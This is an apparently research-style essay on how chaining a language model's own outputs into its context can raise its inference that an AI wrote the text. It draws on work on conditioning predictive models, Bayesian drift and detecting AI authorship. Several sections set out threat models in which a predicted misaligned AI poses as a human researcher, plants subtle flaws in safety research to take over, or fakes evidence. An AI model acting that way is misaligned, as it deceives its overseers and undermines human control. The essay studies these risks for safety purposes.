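# How superhuman intermediate results change a language model's inference about who wrote the text

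## Language models as predictors, and tasks split into steps

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the internet. As a result, it continues a document roughly as the document's likely author would have. People use these models to do long tasks one step at a time, and often keep the result of each step in the context, which is all the text the model can see when it writes the next one. Over many steps, the context can start to look like something no human wrote. The model may then continue the text as an AI author would, and that AI may be untrustworthy.

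Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem that would follow from twelve smaller results, called lemmas, each about a week's work for a good mathematician. She asks a language model to prove the first, pastes the proof into a document, and includes that document in the context when she asks for the next. She repeats this until the document contains twelve flawless proofs. A competent colleague could have proved any one of the lemmas, but people don't produce working documents like this one. Over twelve weeks, a person gets stuck somewhere, proves a lemma in a weaker form than the theorem needs, or leaves a gap that someone else finds later. Published papers look this clean only after months of revision, whereas this is a working file in which a perfect proof directly follows each request. When she then asks for a proof of the theorem itself, the model has to predict how such a file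 continues.

### A prompt as an observation

How much this matters depends on what a language model is doing internally, which is not settled. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists candidates that range from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power, then works out the consequences of one of them, that the model is a predictor. A predictor estimates which text would come next in the world its training data came from. The paper compares the training data to footage from a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then, after scraping and filtering, into training data. To predict the text well, a model needs some representation of what produced it, including the writers and the circumstances they write in.

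On this view, a prompt is an observation. Giving a predictor some text, which is called conditioning, means asking what follows in worlds where that text exists. The predictor infers the hidden causes that most probably produced the text, then uses them to predict a continuation. In an example from the paper, if we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we also learn that the treasure was in the ground yesterday. What a predictor infers from an observation depends on the information it already has. Given the news that Evan Hubinger had left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near family, while one with the information that he grew up there might infer that there had been an earthquake.

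The author is one of these hidden causes. If we ignore the others for a moment, the prediction is a weighted average over possible authors:

P(next text | context) = the sum, over possible authors, of P(author | context) × P(next text | author, context)

The inferred author is the kind of writer that the model's predictions treat as the source of the text. If the context makes a human mathematician nearly certain, the model continues the text as such a mathematician would, and as an AI author becomes more probable, the continuation shifts toward what an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a capable model represents an author but no other causes of the text, since what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. A model that infers an AI author therefore also infers a world in which that AI exists and had some reason to produce the document.

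Saying that a model "infers" an author describes how its predictions change with the context, not the mechanism that produces them. A reader of the forum version of the text by Hubinger and colleagues asked how literally to take the backward reasoning. One of the authors replied that it was a conceptual handle, and that they did not expect models to implement it as such.

The view of language models as predictors also fits some models better than others. Companies usually train the raw predictor, or base model, further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible, but uncertain, that the result is still a predictor, one that now behaves as if it were permanently conditioned on something like "what follows is helpful". More recently, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not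 Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their further-trained versions on more than 10,000 decisions that real people had made in multi-round games such as bargaining and negotiation. The base models predicted people's decisions better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. The further-trained models did better in one-shot textbook games and in the first round of the longer games. So the extra training seems to hurt prediction most once a history has built up, as it has in the mathematician's document. But predicting a move in a game is a different task from guessing who wrote a proof, so it is too early to be confident either way.

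We can condition a predictor only on observations, never on facts, and this limit matters a good deal for the twelve lemmas. Hubinger and colleagues call the result an *observation conditional*. In an example they borrow from earlier work on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the problem of getting at what a model internally represents as true, a camera is pointed at a diamond in a vault. We can ask a predictor what happens given that the camera shows a diamond, but not given that the diamond is there, because a thief may have put a picture in front of the lens.

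Similarly, the mathematician cannot give the model the fact that a human wrote the proofs. If she types "the following proofs are the work of a human" at the top of the file, the model will predict what follows in worlds where that sentence appears above those proofs. These include worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where someone typed it above an AI's output. Labels such as a date or a web address have the same weakness, since people can fake them or get them wrong.

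A small trial in the 2023 paper shows both the use and the limit of observation conditionals. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), a version of GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When the authors put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote a report presented as a full solution. The added words changed what sort of document the model was predicting. The authors could not tell whether the new document was the model's best attempt at a solution or just the kind of text that would appear under such a heading.

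A predictor built differently might partly escape this limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system whose training data distinguishes "someone claimed x" from "x is true". Users could then ask it how probable it is that a human wrote the lemmas, separately from asking what a document claiming human authorship would contain next. But the paper gives requirements rather than a finished algorithm for the step that would separate claims from facts, and its argument that the distinction would carry over to everyday subjects rests on assumptions that still need empirical support.

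### Asking only for what people would write

Hubinger and colleagues propose asking a predictor only for documents that humans would write, preferably humans doing difficult work in a world without powerful AI. They advise against the more obvious approach of having the model predict an AI. They consider text by people, even fairly unusual people, reasonably safe to read and act on. They don't trust text by AI systems in the same way, because some of the AIs that might have written a given document are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers never intended, and a good prediction of a misaligned AI will reproduce what that AI would do. Jermyn's earlier post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, describes a case in which the predicted AI poses as a human researcher and supplies safety research that looks excellent but contains a subtle flaw, which lets the AI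 take over once somebody puts the research into practice.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that this danger can arise before models are themselves superintelligent. If a human researcher tried their best to behave exactly as a malign superintelligence would, nobody should take that person's advice, even though the person is only human, and hundreds of such people could be a serious threat. Likewise, to be dangerous, a model needs only to represent the possibility that dangerous AIs exist and might do harmful things. It doesn't need to have seen one in its training data, because a predictor gives some probability to a hidden AI author anyway, and that probability rises when the text is better than what people usually write.

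They illustrate the rise with chess. An exceptionally strong game from 1990 was probably played by two exceptional humans, while the same game from 2022 was probably played by a computer. As AI systems improve, excellent work of more and more kinds becomes likely to be theirs. The growing share of AI-written text online also raises the starting probability that an AI wrote a given text.

Predicting the AIs of the predicted world is harmless if they would be aligned but dangerous if they would be misaligned. A method that lets the model predict AIs therefore works only in cases that would have turned out well anyway, a circularity the paper acknowledges. It proposes avoiding this problem by having the model predict only humans.

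The weakest part of this argument seems to be the step from "an AI wrote this" to "a dangerous AI wrote this". For a competent proof of a lemma, the most likely AI author may well be an ordinary, widely used assistant. Only experiments can settle how models behave once their context suggests an AI author.

The proposal also limits what a model can do, because a model that predicts only humans can do only what humans could do. Hubinger and colleagues call this limit the max-human level, and define it as what any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, for which they suggest five years. If a prompt asks for anything beyond that level, the model will almost certainly predict an AI author. They hope that the first models able to change the world will do so with abilities below that level, and that people can use those abilities to make the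 next models safe.

### Splitting the work, in series or in parallel

Decomposition, which means dividing a task into subtasks each small enough for a capable human, looks like the obvious way to stay within this limit. If a prompt asks for one lemma rather than a finished proof of a hard theorem, a person could plausibly have written the answer on demand. Decomposition also helps because a model does only a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. Working in steps turns one hard prediction into many easier ones and uses more computation in total. Hubinger and colleagues expect that anyone who wants competitive results from a predictor will have to work this way.

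They argue that even the way a task is split can cause a problem. Models and people are good at different things, so the best split for a model may not be one that any person would choose. Instructions that split the task to suit an AI give the model reason to conclude that there are AIs in the world it is predicting, but splitting it to suit a human may make the work worse.

The subtasks can then run in parallel or in series. In a parallel layout, each subtask has its own context, which doesn't include the results of the others. In a serial layout, the result of one step, called an intermediate result, goes into the context of later steps. The mathematician worked in series, and almost had to, because her lemmas build on each other.

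Hubinger and colleagues favour the parallel layout because feeding a predictor its own output makes the text less plausible as human work. Suppose a predictor writes a year's worth of research, which is then used as the starting point for predicting another year's worth. The input to the second run now includes a year's worth of research that appeared all at once, which is much less likely to be human work than research that took a year. Jermyn had considered a similar approach, in which a model predicts five years of future research and then five more years that build on it. He concluded that having the first five years' research in the present "almost guarantees" that a powerful AI had a hand in it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that their objection rules out most forms of *factored cognition*, a family of methods that answer a hard question by passing sub-questions and their answers between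 many small runs.

Parallel runs allow less depth than runs chained in sequence. In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and colleagues (2022) point out that running in parallel adds research capacity only on parts of a problem that can be worked on separately. They allow that someone might chain runs in sequence despite the risk if long unbroken stretches of thought are both rare and important. Parallel runs also carry risk. If each run has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of predicting a deceptive AI, a thousand runs should produce about one such prediction on average. The number of runs matters much less if their outcomes are strongly correlated because the model already treats such AIs as either likely or unlikely authors in every run.

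Most tasks that are split into parallel steps also end with a step that combines the results. Suppose the twelve lemmas had been independent, and the mathematician had obtained each one in a fresh context. The proof of the theorem would still use all twelve, so they would stay in separate contexts only if she wrote that proof herself. If the model wrote it, all twelve would appear in one context.

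Keeping every request modest doesn't help her at that point, because she limited each request separately and the model conditions on everything in its context. Staying below the max-human level doesn't help either, because that level marks what people could do, while an inference about authorship depends on what they would be likely to do. Twelve weeks of good mathematics is far less than the best possible group could produce in five years, so people could write that file, but they almost never would. Each flawless proof slightly raises the odds that the author isn't human, and twelve of them can raise those odds a lot.

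A model that drew this conclusion would be right, since an AI did write the lemmas. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor given enough of its own work should eventually infer that a predictor like itself wrote it. They don't find this reassuring, because the most likely such predictor isn't guaranteed to be aligned.

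## How evidence about the author adds up from step to step

How far twelve flawless proofs raise the odds of an AI author depends on how often people and AIs write proofs like these. Once we assume some frequencies, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

P(AI | r₁ … rₙ) / P(human | r₁ … rₙ) = P(AI) / P(human) × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where Lᵢ = P(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁, AI) / P(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁, human)

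The symbols r₁ to rₙ are the intermediate results, in the order they appear in the context. The left side is the posterior odds of an AI author, after the model has read all n results. P(AI) / P(human) is the prior odds, before it has read any. Each L is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under an AI author than under a human one, given the results before it.

Suppose the prior odds that an AI wrote the text are 1 to 1,000, and that an AI always answers a request with a flawless proof, while a human mathematician does so half the time. Each flawless proof then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which is weak evidence. After reading one, the model gives an AI author only a 0.2% chance. But the ratios multiply, so ten proofs multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes an AI about as likely as a human. Twelve multiply them by 4,096, which makes an AI about 80% likely.

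| Flawless proofs so far | Chance of an AI author, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Chance of an AI author, prior odds 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 44% |
| 5 | 3% | 76% |
| 7 | 11% | 93% |
| 10 | 51% | 99% |
| 12 | 80% | 99.8% |

If the prior odds that an AI wrote the text are 1 to 10, which might suit a model trained on a web full of AI-written text, an AI becomes the more likely author at the fourth lemma. Raising the prior odds a hundredfold reduces the number of lemmas needed by fewer than seven, so a long enough chain can outweigh almost any prior odds.

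These numbers are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to the likelihood ratio. If a human writes a flawless proof two times in three, the ratio is 1.5, and the probability of an AI author after twelve proofs is only 11%. If a human succeeds five times in six, that probability stays below 1%. If a human succeeds one time in three, it reaches 99.8%. Nobody could estimate these frequencies well enough to say in advance which case applies to a real file.

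### Whether the best humans could have written it

The calculation so far uses the same chance of success at each lemma for every human. But people differ in skill, and someone who has just written eleven flawless proofs is probably very good and will probably manage a twelfth. The formula therefore conditions each result on the earlier ones.

We can allow for this by splitting the human authors into two groups. Suppose ordinary mathematicians have a prior probability of 98.9% and write a flawless proof on request one time in five. Exceptional mathematicians have a prior of 1% and succeed nine times in ten. An AI that always succeeds has the remaining 0.1%.

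After twelve flawless proofs, an ordinary mathematician is effectively ruled out as the author, with about a four in a billion chance of such a record. An exceptional mathematician has a 28% chance. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.28% for the exceptional human and 0.1% for the AI, so the probability that an AI wrote the text is about 26%. This result depends on how likely the best humans are to produce the same record. If an exceptional mathematician succeeds only half the time on each proof, the probability of an AI author rises to about 99.8%.

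Each additional flawless proof is also weaker evidence of an AI author than the one before. If an exceptional human has a nine in ten chance of proving each lemma flawlessly, the first flawless proof multiplies the odds of an AI author by 4.8, the fourth by 1.9 and the sixth by less than 1.2. By then, the only human authors still plausible are people who would probably have written the next proof anyway. It would take 22 flawless proofs to make an AI the more likely author.

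An innocent explanation that predicts the record perfectly never becomes less likely relative to an AI author. Suppose the model assigns a 1% prior to somebody having tidied up the file before sharing it, and such a file would always look flawless. The probability of an AI author then can't rise above about 9%, however many lemmas follow. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues allow that a model that sees surprisingly good research might infer that the field is further along, which would limit how strange an explanation it needs.

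Mistakes are evidence too, and often stronger evidence than successes. If an AI succeeds 99% of the time and an exceptional human 90%, a single gap in a proof divides the odds of an AI author by ten, which cancels the evidence from about 24 flawless proofs. The twelve lemmas are therefore such strong evidence only because none of them contains a mistake.

### Why chaining alone causes no average drift

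A predictor that infers a human author should predict human mistakes. If the mathematician pastes in whatever the model first produces, some of the proofs should have gaps, and each gap is evidence of a human author. On average, this evidence exactly cancels the evidence against a human author from the proofs without gaps.

Let p be the model's current probability of an AI author. The model writes a given result r with probability

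P(r) = p × P(r | AI) + (1 − p) × P(r | human)

Once r is in the context, the probability of an AI author becomes p × P(r | AI) / P(r). To find the average, we weight each possible r by how often the model writes it:

the sum, over all r, of P(r) × p × P(r | AI) / P(r) = p × the sum, over all r, of P(r | AI) = p

P(r) cancels, and the probabilities of everything an AI might write add up to 1. So the expected probability after the next step equals the probability now. The same argument applies at every later step. Statisticians call such a quantity a martingale.

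If a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the author is an AI, and each flawless proof doubles those odds, then sampling from its own predictions produces twelve flawless proofs in a row about once in 800 runs. In those runs, the probability of an AI author rises to 80%. In all other runs, at least one proof has a gap, and the probability falls to zero because the hypothetical AI never makes mistakes. The probability can change a lot in a single run, but its average over all runs stays at 0.1%, however long the chain is.

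*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) gives a version of the same result for a model that chooses actions rather than words. The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If its predictions follow Bayes' rule and it continues the record of its past actions and rewards by sampling from those predictions, its probabilities for the next action stay the same on average.

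This is only arithmetic, but it removes a good deal of the worry about putting results back into the context.

That worry remains only for text that the model didn't simply sample, and people who use models for long tasks produce a lot of it.

### How selection and checking change the average

Suppose the mathematician asks for four drafts of each proof and keeps a flawless one whenever there is one. About 60% of her files are then flawless throughout, compared with roughly one in 800 without selection. A model that assumes such a file is unselected assigns an 80% probability to an AI author, so the average probability over all her files rises from 0.1% to about 49%. If she checks every proof and has the model repair each gap before she pastes it in, every file is flawless and reaches 80%.

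The missing drafts cause the drift. If she asked for the drafts one after another and kept them all in the file, every proof would again be a sample from the model's own predictions, and the average would stay at 0.1%. The same drift can happen without deletion when a file outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, because an early mistake may fall out of the context while later flawless work remains.

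Tools add text that the model didn't write, such as the output of a proof checker or a search engine. If this text is about as good as the model expected, the average stays the same. It drifts if the tools' output is consistently better than the model expects from the people it is predicting.

Joining results from separate contexts also breaks the guarantee. It can lower or raise the average chance of an AI author, but it matters mainly when it hides why the results were so good. If the model writes each of the twelve proofs in a fresh context, and the mathematician joins them without selecting, the average falls. In a single context, an AI author at the first lemma would still be the author at the twelfth. With separate contexts, the model draws the author again for each proof, so only about one file in 4,000 has twelve flawless proofs, and the average chance of an AI author drops to 0.02%.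 The average rises if each prompt asks for the work of an outstanding mathematician and the joined file leaves those prompts out. If the prompts raise the chance of a flawless proof to nine in ten, 28% of the files are flawless, and the average chance of an AI author is about 23%.

Drift can also arise without any help from the user. The cancellation in the derivation needs the same P(r) in both places, so the model must evaluate a text with the same probabilities it used to write it. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a real model would do this, because they expect checking to be easier than producing in general, though they accept that the reverse is true for some problems. For example, a model can check the factors of an enormous number by multiplying them, but it may be unable to find them. A model might therefore write a passage as well as it can and then, when rereading it, detect that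 no real document would contain it. This problem wouldn't arise if the model were better at writing text than at evaluating it.

A model that becomes convinced it is reading its own output is hard to reason about, because anything it writes next is by definition a correct prediction of what it would write. Hubinger and colleagues think developers will have to fix such a model because it would be useless. They are more worried about a model that concludes more broadly that some AI wrote the text, since that model might remain useful and nobody would have a commercial reason to fix it.

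Further training could open a similar gap. A company that rewards its model for correct proofs may get one that routinely writes flawless proofs but still represents human mathematicians as making mistakes. Every proof it wrote would then be evidence against a human author, even if nobody had selected or corrected its output.

### Whether real models hold steady

Researchers have tested the no-drift rule on language models, though with simpler beliefs than those about who wrote a text. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain the rule with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to fill in the rest. Making up results for some of the missing patients gives the model no new information, so on average it shouldn't change the model's prediction for any of the others.

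In three experiments with simple artificial data, Falck and colleagues found violations of the rule in models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predictions held steady over short runs of self-generated data but drifted over longer ones. They call this effect "introspective hallucinations" because the model changes its predictions merely by querying itself.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained to follow instructions, answer the same question many times within one context, so that each answer became part of the evidence for the next. They could read the model's exact probability for every option. The average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers, then settled. They point out that a settled average is necessary for the no-drift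 rule to hold but doesn't prove that it does.

The early drift mostly disappeared when Kim and colleagues put five answers from separate runs at the start of the context. They hadn't selected the answers for quality, so these were a representative sample of the model's behaviour. This fits the calculation for the joined lemmas, where adding results from other contexts did harm mainly when they were unrepresentative.

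The two studies disagree about when drift appears, and neither measured a belief about authorship. Their tests also don't fully fit the lemmas. The order of patients in the drug trial doesn't matter, so the model's prediction should hold steady. The lemmas build on each other, so the model's predictions should change as the file grows, and only its probability of an AI author should stay the same on average. Still, there is little reason to trust models to keep their beliefs about an author steady if they can't do so for a multiple-choice question.

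A model's belief could also drift by hardening. He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cite emerging evidence that reasoning in several rounds may entrench a model's belief instead of correcting it, and they propose using the martingale rule to detect this. If the same happened with authorship, a slight early lean towards either kind of author would grow without new evidence.

### A year of research overnight

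Once we look at the dates, the no-drift result is consistent with Hubinger and colleagues' argument that the improbability compounds each time a user feeds a run's output back in as input, although the two seem to contradict each other.

The first run starts from today and predicts what researchers will write over the next year. The second run also starts from today, but the user has put that year of research in its context as work that already exists. The model predicted this research for the next year, not for today, so the second context isn't a sample from the model's own predictions, and the no-drift result doesn't cover it. Human researchers would almost never produce a year of work by tomorrow, while a powerful AI might, so the likelihood ratio in favor of an AI author is very large. A third run, with two years of research in its context, makes the ratio even larger.

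The user could keep the original dates and let the second run predict the year after next. That avoids the compounding but creates a different danger, which *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* treats separately. The further ahead a model predicts, the more likely it is that somebody in the predicted world builds a dangerous AI before then. Presenting future research as current work is an attempt to get more research without predicting further ahead. The post leaves open how to do this safely.

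For the mathematician, the argument is strong only if the context shows how fast the work went. Her file has no dates, so a predictor would infer the most plausible timing, perhaps twelve weeks. If her software had timestamped every reply and the twelve proofs had appeared within twenty minutes, the timestamps would be much stronger evidence of an AI author than the proofs themselves.

### The floor set by an AI that may already exist

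Hubinger and colleagues argue that compounding evidence is dangerous because a misaligned superintelligence, if one already exists, could fake anything the user might put in a prompt. This explanation doesn't get less likely as the observations get stranger, so they treat the probability the model gives it as a floor. When the probability that human activity would produce an observation falls below that floor, the hidden AI becomes the likelier explanation, and we should expect the model to predict that AI's output.

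Suppose the floor is 0.1% and a prompt contains research that humans would produce with a probability of 1%. The chance that the hidden AI wrote it is then about 9%. If the same context contains a second, equally unlikely piece of research, the probability that humans would produce both falls to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of the hidden AI rises to 91%. If each piece has its own context, the chance stays at 9% in each, which is the reason for preferring parallel runs. The same arithmetic applies to the lemmas, where the model reaches even odds when the probability that humans would produce the record falls to about 1 in 1,000.

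The floor depends on the probabilities the model assigns, and users may misjudge them. Hubinger and colleagues note that uncertainty about what other AI companies are doing could by itself make the floor quite high. A model might also assign a prompt a much lower probability than its user does. For example, one proposal for keeping AIs out of the predicted world is to condition on a nuclear war that sets civilisation back, but if the model treats such a war as extremely unlikely, a hidden AI faking the reports may be the more likely explanation.

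An early form of the argument appears in the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), Jermyn's first post on the subject. A commenter pointed out that if the present world, which we assume to be safe, would rarely lead to the future we ask for, then much of that future's probability must come from other pasts, some of them dangerous. Someone replied by asking why an AI staging strange events should be more likely than people doing something strange. The answer depends on the actual probabilities in each case, and the example of the exceptional mathematician shows how much a good human explanation can change them.

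*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* put the argument into odds form. It assumes that a manipulative AI can bring about any condition the user chooses, so a condition with a natural probability of x multiplies the odds of such an AI by 1/x. The post then considers a plan with two independent steps, one with a 90% chance of success and one with 10%, and compares predicting both steps in a single run with predicting each in its own run. If a run with no conditions has a 90% chance of being free of manipulation, the post's formulas give a 45% chance that the single run is free of manipulation and a 42% chance that both separate runs are. Splitting does slightly worse here because each run carries the initial 10% risk. Splitting is safer only when the two success probabilities add up to less than 2 − 1/n, where n is the chance that an unconditioned run is free of manipulation.

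Jermyn objected in the comments that the argument depends heavily on the AI being able to meet any condition. If the AI has to guess what the user will ask for, and guesses right with probability p, the odds are multiplied by only p/x, where x is the condition's natural probability, and they may even fall. He suggested that users could choose their conditions at random. The post's author, james.lucassen, replied with an example in which the user picks at random from four mutually exclusive conditions, each with a natural probability of one in eight. The AI guesses right one time in four, so the odds double. But they would also double if the user asked for any one of the four to happen, which has a probability of one half. Randomising therefore gains nothing over asking for something less specific, at least in this simple case.

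The objection seems stronger for the lemmas than for the scenarios the two were discussing. An AI that could have written anything had no particular reason to write these twelve proofs, and the formula must include that as evidence against AI authorship. Hubinger and colleagues accept the general point and say that the floor falls when the AI is less able to produce what the user conditions on.

More elaborate evidence doesn't necessarily favor an honest human author. *Conditioning Generative Models* considers a prompt in which a researcher named Alice has solved 47 open problems, with her solutions confirmed by three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers. The post acknowledges that Alice might have taken over the world and manipulated them all. If an AI could fake the confirmations as easily as the solutions, adding them doesn't make an honest human author more likely relative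 to that AI.

### Where the compounding ends

This compounding has a limit. Once the model assigns nearly all its probability to a predictor like itself having written the text, another flawless proof barely changes that probability, because the model already predicts it. The important uncertainty is then which AI wrote the text, and further proofs may not reduce it.

Suppose the prior odds of an AI author to a human one are 1 to 1,000, with nine-tenths of the AI probability belonging to ordinary assistants and one-tenth to misaligned AIs. Suppose also that both kinds of AI always write flawless proofs, and that each flawless lemma favors an AI author over a human by a likelihood ratio of 2. After twelve such lemmas, the probability is 72% for an ordinary assistant and 8% for a misaligned AI. The ratio between them is still nine to one, and more lemmas wouldn't change it. The probability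 of a misaligned author has risen from 0.01% to 8% only because the probability of a human author has fallen to about 20%.

Similarly, one prompt in Jermyn's first post credits Alice with 132 correct proofs to rule out that she is an overconfident human. The proofs do rule this out, but either a genuinely helpful researcher or a misaligned AI playing along could have written them. To tell those two apart, the post uses scenarios in which a misaligned AI would gain by revealing itself.

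The inference may not end there, because a model that attributes the text to a predictor still has to infer whom that predictor was predicting. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a series of predictors predicting one another could end in an AI with goals of its own.

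## What in the earlier results points to an AI author

The arithmetic so far used only whether each lemma's proof was flawless. The mathematician's file contains much more evidence about who wrote the proofs, including their wording and the wording of her own requests. Some of that evidence exists only because the work is better than what people produce. The rest appears in almost anything an AI writes, including work any student could do, so splitting a task into steps that a person could do doesn't remove it.

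### Work that people couldn't have done

The clearest sign is a single result that a human would be very unlikely to produce. Suppose the seventh lemma is a problem that specialists have failed to solve for forty years, and a two-page proof follows directly after the request. If an AI would always produce such a proof and a human would do so one time in 10,000, this result multiplies the odds of an AI author by 10,000, compared with 4,096 for all twelve lemmas together in the earlier example. The proof counts as evidence only if the model recognises that it is correct. Decomposition should keep results like this out of the context, but only if the mathematician can tell in advance which lemmas are that hard.

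Even if each result is modest, together they can be more work than a person could do in the time available. Timestamps show this most directly, but the text can contain other evidence of how quickly the work was done. Suppose the mathematician mentions a Thursday seminar in her first request, and in her twelfth, after two hundred pages of proofs, she says the same seminar is still two days away. A predictor can infer that the proofs took hours or days rather than months.

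Breadth of expertise can rule people out even faster. Suppose the third lemma needs number theory, the seventh fluid dynamics and the ninth a technique from database design. If one researcher in a thousand could write each proof, and the three skills were unrelated, only one in a billion could write all three. Real skills overlap, so the real proportion is higher, but models seem able to use subject matter to narrow down an author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers on language processing in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. Given five keywords about a paper's topic and asked for two researchers working on that problem, the model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model was right for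 76% of the papers.

If only a few people could plausibly have written each part of a text that combines three distant subjects, there may be no one who could have written all of it. A team of specialists would explain the breadth as well as an AI would, but teams tend to leave traces, such as clashing notation, so a consistent voice throughout the file is evidence against a team.

Whether an absence of errors suggests superhuman work depends on the kind of error. Most mathematicians could write twelve proofs without a spelling mistake, but not without a logical gap. An AI assistant usually spells every word correctly even when it proves the wrong statement. In one of the stories that Desai and colleagues used, a person had retold an AI's plot about a lantern and a firefly. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, correctly attributed the wording to a human, citing slips such as "mistook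 greatness with size", and the plot to an AI, citing its stock choices and the moral stated at the end.

### What almost any AI text carries

Prose style can reveal an AI author even when the text shows no superhuman skill. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) compared people's answers to questions with answers by ChatGPT and by Mistral-7B, a small early model, after matching them for length because AI answers tend to be longer. In a classifier that used more than sixty stylistic features, the most informative were how often stock AI phrases appeared and how much the text's predictability varied from sentence to sentence. AI text was also more predictable overall, meaning that a language model gave its words higher probabilities. A language model has this information as it reads, because it already assigns a probability to every word.

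Different companies' models also have different writing habits. According to descriptions generated by the models that Desai and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT models hedge their claims and rely on aphorisms, Anthropic's Claude is charitable towards opposing views, and Google's Gemini piles up adjectives and clichés. The descriptions also mention that GPT tends to leave out the comma before the last item in a list and that Claude puts spaces around its dashes. Some of these habits could appear even in a proof about prime numbers.

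Some cues that work for ordinary AI text may mislead a model about superhuman work. The models in the study treated precise factual and technical detail as a sign of human ideas, presumably because much AI writing is generic. An outstanding proof is full of precise detail, so a model relying on this cue would count the detail as evidence of a human author.

The requests in the file are also evidence. For example, each proof might follow a line such as "Subtask 7 of 12: prove Lemma 7 using Lemmas 2 and 5. Return only the proof." People rarely write to colleagues like this, and a colleague would rarely answer twelve such requests without asking a question or criticizing how a lemma is stated. These exchanges would suggest an AI author even if the proofs were mediocre.

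Chat software usually labels the model's earlier replies as the assistant's, so the model hardly needs to infer the author from the quality of the proofs. The gradual build-up of evidence matters more when somebody has pasted the results into a plain document, or when the prompt presents them as the work of people.

### How well models recognise AI writing

Desai and colleagues tested this ability directly. They gave each model a single document and one prompt, with no worked examples, tools or web access. They asked separately about the document's ideas (what its author decided to say) and its prose (the words that express those ideas). For each, the model had to list its evidence with quotations, name the deciding factor and estimate what share an AI had produced, from 0 to 1. The researchers counted an estimate of 0.5 or more as a verdict of AI.

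The documents came from 24 public datasets of peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction, web text and academic writing. Ten models judged 36,427 of them. To measure change over time, the researchers also ran 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on a sample of 860 documents. They ran Fable 5.2 only on the sample because of its cost.

Since ideas and prose can each come from a person or an AI, there are four kinds of document. The accuracy figures below give each kind equal weight.

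| Model | Prose correct | Ideas correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 94% | 97% | 91% |

GPT-4o did little better than guessing, so this ability is recent. Baidya and colleagues found that asking a language model worked much worse than training a detector, probably because they tested older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini. By late 2026 the best models were about as accurate on prose as Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was still much less accurate.

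Accuracy also closely tracked general capability. Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. More capable models also tend to be newer, and newer models have been trained on more AI-written text, so we can't tell from the correlation whether capability or training data explains the accuracy. This may not matter much for the mathematician, because the models that can prove her lemmas flawlessly are probably also the ones that can recognise an AI's writing.

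Models differed most on 50 short stories in which a person had retold an AI's plot in their own words. Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to an AI in 98% of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in 72%, Opus 5.5 in 64%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%. IdeaLens, a detector that researchers trained for this task, reached 68%. Fifty stories are too few to make these percentages precise, but the gap between 49 correct answers and 15 is too wide to be chance. The stories also strongly affect averages taken over the four kinds of document. Argon judged the ideas correctly in 92% of the 860 documents, but its average over the four kinds was about 80%, mainly because of these stories.

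A model can also score well on stories with AI ideas and human prose by attributing nearly everything to an AI. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model, also reached 98% on these stories, but it wrongly attributed the prose of 98% of them to an AI. On the full set of documents, it credited an AI with the ideas in about half of the cases where an AI had only worded or reworded a person's ideas. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed both the ideas and the prose of every fully human document in the sample, so its result looks genuine and suggests that content can reveal an AI author even when a person has written every sentence. It is less clear whether this holds for proofs, because they have no plot or moral.

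### How much one document can weigh

These accuracy figures imply likelihood ratios much larger than the 2 assumed for a flawless proof. Opus 5.5 attributed only 0.1% of 9,687 human-written English documents to an AI, while it recognised 93% of AI prose. Its verdict of "AI" is therefore about 930 times more probable for AI prose than for human prose. One such verdict, on a document of about 750 words on average, is nearly as much evidence as ten flawless proofs in the earlier example. If the odds of an AI author start at 1 to 1,000, it raises the probability to 48%.

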